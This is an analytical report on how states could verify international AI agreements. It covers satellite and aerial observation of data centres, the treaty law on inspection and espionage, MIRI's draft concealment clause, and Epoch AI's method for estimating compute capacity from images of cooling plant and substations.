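# Legal rights to verify AI compute and facilities: overflight, inspection and unilateral access

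## What there is to verify, and what makes an inspection unilateral

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. For AI, this mainly means checking compute, the computing capacity developers use to train and run their systems. A state may want to check because it has signed a limit on AI training, or it may have signed nothing and want to know what a rival is building.

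No treaty in force appears to give one state a right to inspect another's AI facilities, and so far there are only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The question is timely in late 2026 because the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the only concrete mechanism described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

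### The physical traces of training

Developers build large AI systems from algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are information and can cross a border through a cable. Compute is physical, which is why Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect controls on it to be easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it using a large set of examples, and the chips that share this work must keep passing results to one another. Developers therefore use highly specialised chips and usually cluster them in large data centres for efficiency, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. One H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, draws 700 watts, according to CodeSOTA's specifications page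 *H100 SXM* (2026). Ten thousand of them draw 7 megawatts. Servers, network equipment and cooling raise the total to roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the whole site needs 10 to 15 megawatts, which requires substations and power lines. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the site must remove. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the research organisation Epoch AI, name cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. They put the threshold for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts.

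The chips can also be traced before anyone installs them, because a state that wants thousands of AI chips has few places to get them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced production requires.

Concealment is still possible. Developers cluster their chips because it is efficient, but a state that wants to hide its chips can give up some efficiency by spreading them out. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They add that a ban on large runs would push violators toward distributed training.

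### From chips to FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the most powerful systems of that year took approximately 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or of all the chips in a building.

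The H100-equivalent expresses the same speed in units of familiar hardware. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents computes as fast as 10,000 H100s, whatever chips it holds. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of over 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, drawing over 10 gigawatts. That works out to around 670 watts per unit, less than an H100 draws on its own, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. The unit measures performance, so an observer who knows only a site's power supply has to guess which chips are inside to estimate its H100-equivalents.

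A training threshold is the value of one of these quantities above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten note that negotiators can set it in total FLOP or in FLOP/s, and the choice changes what an inspector has to check. An inspector can check a FLOP/s limit by counting chips, because it restricts what a building may contain. A limit on total FLOP restricts how much computation the chips may perform over weeks or months, so a chip count shows only whether they could have exceeded it. Wasil and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of violation, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs.

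The conversion between the two is short. The speed of a cluster is the speed of each chip times the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* explains. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so for 10,000 of them:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Training runs achieve well below the chips' peak performance. Assuming, for illustration, that the chips sustain 40 percent of peak, the site delivers about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A facility near the smallest size that satellites reliably find could therefore repeat a leading 2024 training run in about a month.

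Thresholds of this kind are a proxy for danger, and they are going out of date. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic premises, that better algorithms may drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do. If that happens, negotiators will have to keep lowering the thresholds, which will then cover smaller and smaller facilities.

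### Four questions about a data centre

A verifier may ask whether a site exists, how large it is, what is running on it, and whether there are other sites. Each of the first three questions requires more access than the one before. The fourth requires a search of the whole territory, because even full access to a known site can't rule out others.

The easy part of verification is confirming that a facility exists. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls data centres and their power sources visible physical infrastructure, which is plainly true of the large ones. Epoch AI has built a public catalogue of such sites from permits, company documents and satellite images, without any government's help.

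An outside observer can estimate a site's size. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting its energy supply into an approximate number of operations, but they concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. An inspector inside the building can establish the size by counting the chips, and can also compare their identifiers with the host's declared inventory and look for tampering. This requires no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

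It is much harder to learn what the chips are doing, even for someone standing next to them, because the same racks can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Harack and colleagues hold that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations from outside, and they see little use in monitoring them unilaterally. Access to the site may not be enough either, as Wasil and colleagues think inspections will probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep logs of their activity.

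Scher and Thiergart propose using such records for what they call compute accounting. The operator registers what every chip did, the verifier confirms the register, and both then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million at the assumed 40 percent utilisation, and nearly 3 million even at the 16-bit peak. An operator who can account for 23 million, leaving only 1 million unexplained, has therefore shown that no such run took place there. Confirming the register is difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

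The example also shows why the fourth question is needed. Seven sites of that size, each with a million unexplained hours, together have enough for the run. And an undeclared site, one that falls under the rules but that its host has never reported, has no register to confirm. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such capacity "dark compute" and treats detecting it as a critical challenge for any agreement. A search can reveal hidden capacity, but finding nothing may mean only that the searchers looked in the wrong place. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, detection of hidden capacity will be the first part of a verification system to fail.

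### Four grades of independence

The usual classification of verification methods comes from Wasil and colleagues, who sorted ten of them by the access they require:

- **National technical means** need little or no access: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** are inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
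- **Hardware-dependent methods** rely on rules about the chips themselves, which would report their location or any prohibited use.

In arms control, "national technical means" has a narrower sense, referring chiefly to satellites and signals collection. That sense is more useful here because recruiting an informant abroad raises different legal questions from photographing a facility from above.

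Wasil and colleagues define access-dependent methods in their abstract as ones that require the suspected state's approval, but later as ones that require an international agreement that includes that state. A state whose approval is needed can refuse an inspection on the day, whereas one that consented years earlier in an agreement has no further say. Classifying methods by access groups these two cases together, although for a state that suspects its rival of cheating, the difference determines whether anybody gets in.

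Harack and colleagues use "unilateral" for techniques that work without the other state's cooperation, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, and contrast these with cooperative verification. A unilateral right, as used here, is agreed in advance, but one state can then use it on its own decision, without fresh consent from the host or a vote of an international body. An inspection under such a right is cooperative in Harack and colleagues' terms, because the host has to let the inspectors in. Inspections can be sorted into four grades of independence by who decides on them and when the host consents.

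A state that watches a facility from outside doesn't need the host's cooperation. It can choose the target and the timing, and the host may not know it is watching. However, it can see only the roofs, cooling plant and power lines.

A state with a unilateral right can get closer to a site and still chooses when to do so, within agreed limits. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the Treaty on Open Skies gave its members comparable rights to fly over one another's territory.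 Treaties between two states typically rely on the parties' own inspectors. They did so 95 percent of the time in the database the paper uses, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties.

Agreements with many members more often rely on an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A state that suspects a violation can give the agency its evidence and ask for a visit, but the agency's staff carry out the inspection and write the report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and that hundreds of mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate. In exchange, the suspicious state gives up control over whether, when and how closely a site is inspected. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons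 Convention, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, fall between the two grades because a member state demands the inspection and an international body sends the team.

Some AI proposals follow the institutional model. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assigns the checking of chip use to an international agency. Daley imagines a secretariat under joint American and Chinese control that compares records of chip use with inventories and requests access when the evidence suggests a breach. How independent this arrangement is would depend on whether the host could refuse those requests.

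Visits by invitation are the least independent, because the host picks the site, the date and the guests, and can cancel. An invited visitor may well see more than any satellite or treaty inspector, including records and staff that no agreement would open, but only what the host wants to show. The closest current equivalent for AI is a White House accord whose signatory companies each agreed to hire their own external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No foreign state takes part in these audits.

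### Consent given in advance

An inspection is unilateral when the inspecting state alone decides to use its right to inspect, even though the host had to agree to that right. Under international law, one state's officials may not exercise its powers on another state's territory without permission, so a lawful inspection there always rests on consent.

A lease works in much the same way. A tenant who signs a clause allowing the landlord to inspect on a day's notice does not get to decide again each time the landlord rings. The comparison fails at enforcement, since a landlord can go to court, while a foreign inspector facing a locked gate usually has nobody who can enforce access. The earlier consent still matters, because a state that turns away inspectors it has bound itself to admit is in breach whatever the building contains, and the other side can respond without first proving what was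 inside. If the state had made no such commitment, declining to invite inspectors would break no promise, and others could infer little from its refusal.

This is also why governments bargain hard over such rights before granting them. The host has to consent without knowing which building the inspectors will choose, or what will be in it by then. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement, not a technical expert's, of how much uncertainty it could accept, weighed against the opportunities for espionage that every visit would create. The two sides had other differences, but they never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that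 year did not cover underground tests.

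## What a state may do without the other side's permission

A state with no right to inspect its rival can still watch it from outside. The law on such monitoring depends mostly on where the state puts its sensors.

### From the air

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, recognises in Article 1 that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, including its territorial waters. Under Article 3, aircraft used in military, customs or police services are state aircraft and may not fly over another state without authorisation. Article 8 sets the same condition for pilotless aircraft, which include drones.

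A government could charter a private plane instead, because Article 5 allows civil aircraft on unscheduled flights to cross another party's territory without prior permission. But the host may order the plane to land and may search it. It may also close areas to foreign aircraft for military necessity or public safety, and Article 36 lets it prohibit or regulate cameras in any aircraft over its territory. National law, in the United States as elsewhere, determines who may photograph what from the air. These powers allow a host to keep foreign cameras out of the airspace above a data centre.

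The Soviet Union had not joined the convention in 1960, but the parties had recognised every state's sovereignty over its airspace, whether or not it was a member. The U-2 affair of that year showed how firmly governments held to that principle. On 1 May, a missile brought down a U-2, a high-flying American reconnaissance plane, near Sverdlovsk, deep inside Soviet territory. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had taken off from Pakistan and meant to land in Norway. Wright (1960) writes in *Legal Aspects of the U-2 Incident* that the United States had been making such flights for four years, after Moscow refused the "open skies" proposal President Eisenhower made at the 1955 summit, which would have permitted aerial observation.

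The best evidence of the law is how the United States reacted to the downing of the U-2. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* points out that it did not protest the shootdown or Powers's trial and imprisonment. It eventually admitted that the flight was a deliberate military intelligence mission. President Eisenhower suspended the flights, and President Kennedy ordered that they not resume. Two months after the U-2 came down, a Soviet fighter shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane over the Barents Sea. This time the United States did protest, insisting that its plane had stayed over the high seas.

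*The Relationship between the Remote Sensing Principles and Customary International Law* (Harrington, 2016) distinguishes penetrative reconnaissance, conducted from inside a state's sovereign space, from peripheral reconnaissance, conducted from international space. One of the two cases is penetrative and the other peripheral. International law generally permits peripheral reconnaissance, but from aircraft it reveals little about data centres. Territorial waters end 22 kilometres from the coast. From a plane just beyond them, at an altitude of 20 kilometres, the line of sight to a site 100 kilometres inland is at an angle of about nine degrees to the ground. The plane's cameras would capture the walls through a good deal of haze, and hardly any of the roof.

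### From orbit

The United States needs no permission from China to fly a satellite over a Chinese data centre, because the satellite is in outer space and therefore outside Chinese territory. Under the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty, all states are free to explore and use outer space (Article I), and no state can claim sovereignty over any part of it (Article II). The treaty has 118 parties, including all the major spacefaring nations. A commercial imaging company has the same freedom, but its home state must authorise and supervise it and is responsible for what the company does (Article VI).

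Neither of the first two articles mentions photographing the ground. States settled whether it is allowed mostly by their conduct. Harrington traces the right to pass overhead to Sputnik, which orbited above many countries in 1957 without protest. States took longer to accept photography. The Soviet Union at first claimed that reconnaissance satellites were illegal, but it began flying its own in 1962 and later dropped the objection.

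No treaty sets the height where airspace ends. This rarely matters, because planes and balloons fly at a few tens of kilometres and satellites orbit well above 100. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States at about 18 kilometres in early 2023, the US government treated it as an intruder in American airspace and shot it down.

The nearest thing to a code for satellite imaging is the UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986). During the negotiations, which took fifteen years, some governments wanted a rule that nobody could image a country's territory without its prior consent. They lost. The observed state received some lesser rights instead:

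- It may obtain the raw and processed data about its territory as soon as they exist, without discrimination and at reasonable cost, along with whatever analysis is available (Principle XII).
- It may ask the observing state for consultations, mainly about taking part in the work and sharing its benefits (Principle XIII).
- The observing state must not act in a way that harms its "legitimate rights and interests" (Principle IV).

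Harrington notes that a state has no reason to use its consultation right if it doesn't know a satellite is observing it.

Even these rights probably do not apply when a state is checking on AI facilities. Principle I defines remote sensing as observation for the purpose of managing natural resources, land use and the environment. A government that photographs a data centre to see whether its owner is breaking a training limit has none of those purposes, so it does not have to offer the host a copy. A company that photographs the same building while mapping land use might have to offer one.

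The host could still invoke Principle IV, which Harrington says restates existing law, and argue that pictures of a sensitive site harm its legitimate interests whatever their purpose. But it would then have to explain why decades of photographs by military satellites, many of them its own or its allies', did not harm the legitimate interests of the states they photographed. The principles are in any case a resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote, and not a treaty. Harrington argues that many of them have become binding as custom, but concedes that custom is hard to determine.

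### Agents and intrusions

A satellite can't read a chip's logs, so a government that wants to know what a foreign data centre is computing may consider recruiting someone inside it or breaking into its network.

Harrington regards it as settled that espionage does not in itself violate international law. She relies on the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law of cyber operations by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought together. The argument is that states may do whatever no rule forbids, that no treaty bans peacetime spying, and that nearly every government does it. The United States holds a strong form of this view. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory.

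The Soviet Union took an older, opposing view in its early objections to satellites, claiming that all espionage was illegal. Quincy Wright, the American lawyer who had analysed the U-2 case, argued in 1962 that a state violates another's territorial integrity when it sends agents there against that state's laws. On this view, the fact that all states spy does little to show that spying is lawful. Customary law requires both a general practice and a belief that the law allows or requires it, and governments that deny their spying when caught are hardly asserting a right.

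Others think international law has no rule on peacetime espionage. Richard Falk, another American international lawyer, observed in the same year that traditional international law largely ignored it and left captured spies to the criminal law of the state that caught them. If so, calling an act espionage makes it neither lawful nor unlawful, and a lawyer has to examine the act itself, such as a trespass or damage to a machine. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual, from 2017, comes close to this position, concluding that cyber espionage is not unlawful as such but that the method may be. This seems the most defensible position of the three, since it explains why governments rarely sue one another over spying and why the United States had no legal answer when the Soviet Union shot down its plane.

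Governments disagree about whether reading a computer from abroad breaks international law. The British government said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty limiting cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. Intervention requires coercion, and secretly copying a file coerces nobody. France took a stricter position in 2019, saying that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems may by itself violate French sovereignty. The African Union went furthest, declaring in 2024 that any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure on another's territory is unlawful.

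A government that copies a foreign data centre's job records over the internet is probably acting lawfully in the American and British view, but unlawfully in the African Union's. France's position is close to the African Union's. Many who accept remote collection still consider it a breach of sovereignty to send an agent into the server hall. In either case, the host state can prosecute anyone it catches, as the Soviet Union did with the U-2 pilot Gary Powers. Buying commercial satellite images or reading a grid operator's published load figures involves no intrusion.

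The power grid is a more dangerous target than the data centre. A utility's internal records would show how much electricity a suspected site uses, and copying them does no damage. But an intruder who can read the load on a substation may also be able to switch it off. Engineers who discover the intrusion can't tell which was intended, so a state that breaks into a grid to verify an AI agreement could appear to be preparing for war.

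### Watching that a treaty protects

A state therefore has some freedom to observe a rival's sites, but without a treaty, no general rule prevents the rival from roofing over a site or building a decoy beside it. The satellites themselves have little legal protection. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have due regard for each other's interests in space and to consult before any activity there that could cause harmful interference, but it does not explicitly ban dazzling a foreign satellite's camera.

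The United States and the Soviet Union changed this between themselves in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Under Article XII, each party was to use its national technical means to check on the other "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things to impede them. Harrington argues that by agreeing to verify with satellites in a lawful manner, both governments showed that they already considered satellites lawful. This is more convincing than Andersson Sundén and colleagues' view that such clauses legalised surveillance. The treaty added the two duties on the state under observation, so each side had now promised not to obstruct surveillance it had previously only tolerated.

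The reference to recognised principles of law also limits what the clause protects. The clause would not have protected a U-2 flying over Sverdlovsk, so the Soviet Union could have continued to shoot such planes down.

Later treaties repeated the formula, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010. None of these treaties is still in force, nor is the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and START I expired in 2009. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, after the one extension its text allowed. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, have never had an arms treaty of this kind with each other.

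The formula is less certain to work among many states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues searched for it in the arms-control database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found 10 clauses against interference and 7 against concealment, all bilateral, and concluded that a multilateral AI treaty that left national technical means unobstructed would be novel.

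That overstates it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites similar language in Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to all states. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had more than twenty parties, included both kinds of clause in Article XV. The database may classify these treaties differently, since the test ban has never entered into force and the European treaty began as a bargain between two blocs. The count also comes from a two-day research sprint and gives only totals, so readers cannot see how the researchers coded each treaty. It is still fair evidence that such clauses have mostly suited pairs of rivals with their own satellites. A state without satellites gives up its freedom to hide and gets little in return unless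 someone shares satellite images with it.

### The clause in MIRI's draft

MIRI's researchers have drafted the multilateral version twice, as *Article X* of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website and as Article X of a longer text by Scher and colleagues, which adds a commentary. In both, each party agrees not to interfere with the others' national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the language from the ABM Treaty.

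The borrowed clause protects only those national technical means that a party uses consistently with international law, so it brings in the unresolved argument about cyber intrusion. On the African Union's view of the law, China would plainly not be interfering if it found American software in the network of a Chinese data centre and removed it. Scher and colleagues' commentary describes national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, which suggests that they did not intend to protect implants. But their text also has parties verify with "their own capabilities, including intelligence community resources", and an American lawyer could argue that this includes implants. A treaty intended for signature would have to name the methods it covered.

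*Article X* protects human sources far more than any earlier arms treaty did. An engineer who gives credible information about a concealed data centre to the treaty's agency, or directly to another party, is a protected whistleblower. The engineer's own government may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and other parties must offer them asylum. Under ordinary law, an official who gives state secrets to a foreign government commits one of the most serious crimes, so parties would have to rewrite their espionage statutes. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China doing so for staff at a military site. Scher and colleagues include the article because they expect satellites and other technical means to miss some dangerous violations.

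States outside the agreement have no obligations under it and may conceal whatever they like. *Article X* encourages parties to help one another monitor these states but doesn't require them to. The parties have only the general freedom to observe non-parties from orbit and from the high seas.

In the 2025 text, Scher and colleagues add a paragraph under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort on top of their existing intelligence services. The agreement's technical body would have to pass both countries everything it received, unfiltered. Each could then compare its own pictures with the other's declarations and ask for a challenge inspection if they did not match. The other parties would have to trust what the technical body told them.

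### When a roof is concealment

It is unclear how the ban on deliberate concealment would apply to a data centre. Missile treaties dealt with objects that a satellite could see and count if nobody covered them. A data centre's chips are indoors from the start, and nobody could sensibly call the roof over them a breach. But the cooling plant often stands in the open, where satellite images of it can show that the site is a data centre. An operator that built a screen and a partial roof over its chillers after the treaty took effect might therefore be in breach.

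A roof over the chillers would certainly impede verification by satellite. Whether it was a deliberate concealment measure depends on why the operator built it. He can say that it reduces noise for the neighbours or keeps out snow and dust. A full roof would be harder to justify, because chillers have to release their heat into the open air and work worse under cover. If he accepts worse cooling at one site but leaves the chillers uncovered at all his others, the other side has reason to ask what is different about that site.

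In the 1970s American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather off while they worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites. The United States denied any breach but eventually made the shelters smaller. The ABM Treaty already provided that its ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices. START I and New START later exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

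MIRI's drafts contain no such exception. Under a strict reading, any operator who covers a plant partly for secrecy could be in violation, even if the aim is only to hide it from commercial competitors. If "deliberate" is instead read to mean intending to defeat the treaty, almost no operator would be found in violation, since the other side would have to prove the operator's intent. An exception for existing buildings and ordinary weather protection would help in some marginal cases, but it would also give every violator an excuse.

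An underground hall is a better hiding place and also harder to judge. A government might put a data centre inside a mountain to protect it from missiles, which is a legitimate reason for a military site and would apply with or without a treaty. If the host has declared the hall and admits inspectors, the lack of an overhead view does little harm. The clause would still prohibit the hall, because it forbids measures that impede national technical means and makes no allowance for other ways of checking. The problem is worse at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to those sites, so the outside view would matter more where the host had the strongest reason to block it.

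If the host has not declared the hall, it is already violating its duty to report the chips inside, but proving that violation requires evidence that there are chips in the mountain. Under the concealment clause, the accuser could instead point to camouflage netting over the ventilation shafts, or a power line that the host has buried for no evident reason, and demand an explanation before it knows what the hall contains. The accuser would still be inferring concealment from appearances, and a host with a genuine bunker to protect could look the same from outside.

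The INF Treaty dealt with roofs more practically. For its first few years, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at certain missile bases and bring the missiles out for satellites to photograph. The host had six hours to comply. Neither side had to prove why the other had built a roof. An AI agreement could similarly let operators screen their chillers as long as they uncovered them on request. This would do little for a data hall under a mountain, which only an on-site inspector could check.

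## Estimating a known data centre's capacity from outside

A data centre's chillers, which an operator might want to screen from satellites, are the best outside evidence of how much computing it can do. Nearly all of a site's electricity turns into heat, so an analyst can work out roughly how much power the chips can draw from how much heat the cooling plant removes. From that, the analyst can estimate how many chips there are and how large a model they could train. Each step adds error, and the largest error usually comes from guessing the type of chip.

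### Reading the buildings

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst should look for at sites that can draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The resolution of an image is the length of ground that one pixel covers, and different features need different resolutions:

| What the analyst wants to know | What to look for | Resolution needed |
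|---|---|---|
| When construction started and roofs went on | Cleared land, new buildings | 10 m |
| Which building holds the chips | The largest one, usually with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
| How power reaches the site | Substations with transformers and thin steel frames; gas turbines with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| What backup power it has | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the main building | 50 cm |
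| How many cooling towers it has | Large blocks with a few wide fans on top | 50 cm |
| How many air-cooled chillers it has | Smaller boxes with a grid of small fans | Better than 30 cm |

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a burden for a researcher but not for a government.

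No single feature is enough to identify a data centre. A warehouse can have the same footprint and roof, but it has loading bays around its edges where a data hall has power and cooling equipment. A substation next door may serve a different customer. Substations also look different from country to country. Operators in the UAE may put them indoors because of the heat, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that in China a plain rectangular building often covers them, with only the cables visible. Images from the construction period help because, before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

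Analysts can also use images of a building site to check its owner's claims. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the UAE, announced that it had broken ground at Ajman on a site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so that claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April, in which the foundations were still unfinished.

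An image taken eighteen days before the announcement can't disprove it, although that is very little time to finish the foundations and put up a steel frame. The later images are better evidence, because they show builders still laying what look like concrete slabs in late May and June, and the metal framework only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule had also slipped. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was promising only an "initial project phase" by December 2026. A foreign government with these images would have known that the capacity was coming late, but not whether the company had meant to mislead anyone.

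### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI's researchers found that they could predict how much heat a cooling unit removes from features visible in an image: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. They fitted their model to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. To get from there to the power of a whole site, they use two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

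Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computers and their network equipment draw. The cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, and dividing by the cooling overhead excludes that heat. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

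One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Applying the model to these figures gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

Few sites allow such an exact check. According to Epoch AI, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model's results have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, such as estimates based on known chip counts. Epoch's further analysis suggests that four out of five of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model is probably less accurate than these figures suggest, because Epoch adjusted it using the same reference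 data. Most of the sites in the database are also in the United States, and their operators file permits and have no treaty limit to evade.

Bigger errors occur when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It noticed the mistake because the result was far too high for a building of that size. It might not have noticed a mistake that inflated the result by only 50%.

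*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which launched Epoch AI's public catalogue, argues that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. This is true of most large sites, but Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover this design. Epoch expects the design to become less viable as operators pack more power into each building, but a state that wanted to conceal its capacity could accept the extra cost. Wasil and colleagues point out that it could also pump the heat into a large body of water.

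xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation reports that Epoch's calculations for the site gave a range of approximately 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

The substations allowed a closer estimate, but only with the local utility's help. In July 2024 the utility published an annotated satellite image that gave one substation's capacity as 8 megawatts and a planned one's as 150. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so an analyst could infer another 150 megawatts, for a total of 308. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested 300. Substation capacity may also understate the supply where a site generates its own power. Photographs from a chartered flight showed that Colossus had 35 gas turbines in April 2025.

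Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range further. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch collected six estimates from chillers, substations, turbines, chip counts and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. A government checking a less open rival would have fewer of these sources and depend more on the cooling model.

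### From megawatts to chips

At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 200 to 500 megawatts estimated for Colossus would supply about 133,000 to 333,000 chips. The stated number, 200,000, is well inside that range, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because 1.5 kilowatts equals the published 300 megawatts divided by the stated 200,000 chips. Assuming 1 kilowatt, which is also reasonable for an H100, would give a range of 200,000 to 500,000.

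The ratio varies much more between sites with different chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 megawatts of IT power support 81,000 H100-equivalents at a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that 237 megawatts support 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each.

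An analyst who assumed 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at every site would estimate 113,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, which is 40 percent too many, and 263,000 at Omaha in 2028, which is less than a third of what Epoch expects. The Omaha error is much larger than the usual error of the cooling model, and it is more dangerous than an overestimate because it would make a violator look compliant.

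According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continue, computing capacity per watt at record-setting sites will double in about two years. If an agreement fixed the conversion from power to computing capacity, the figure would soon be out of date.

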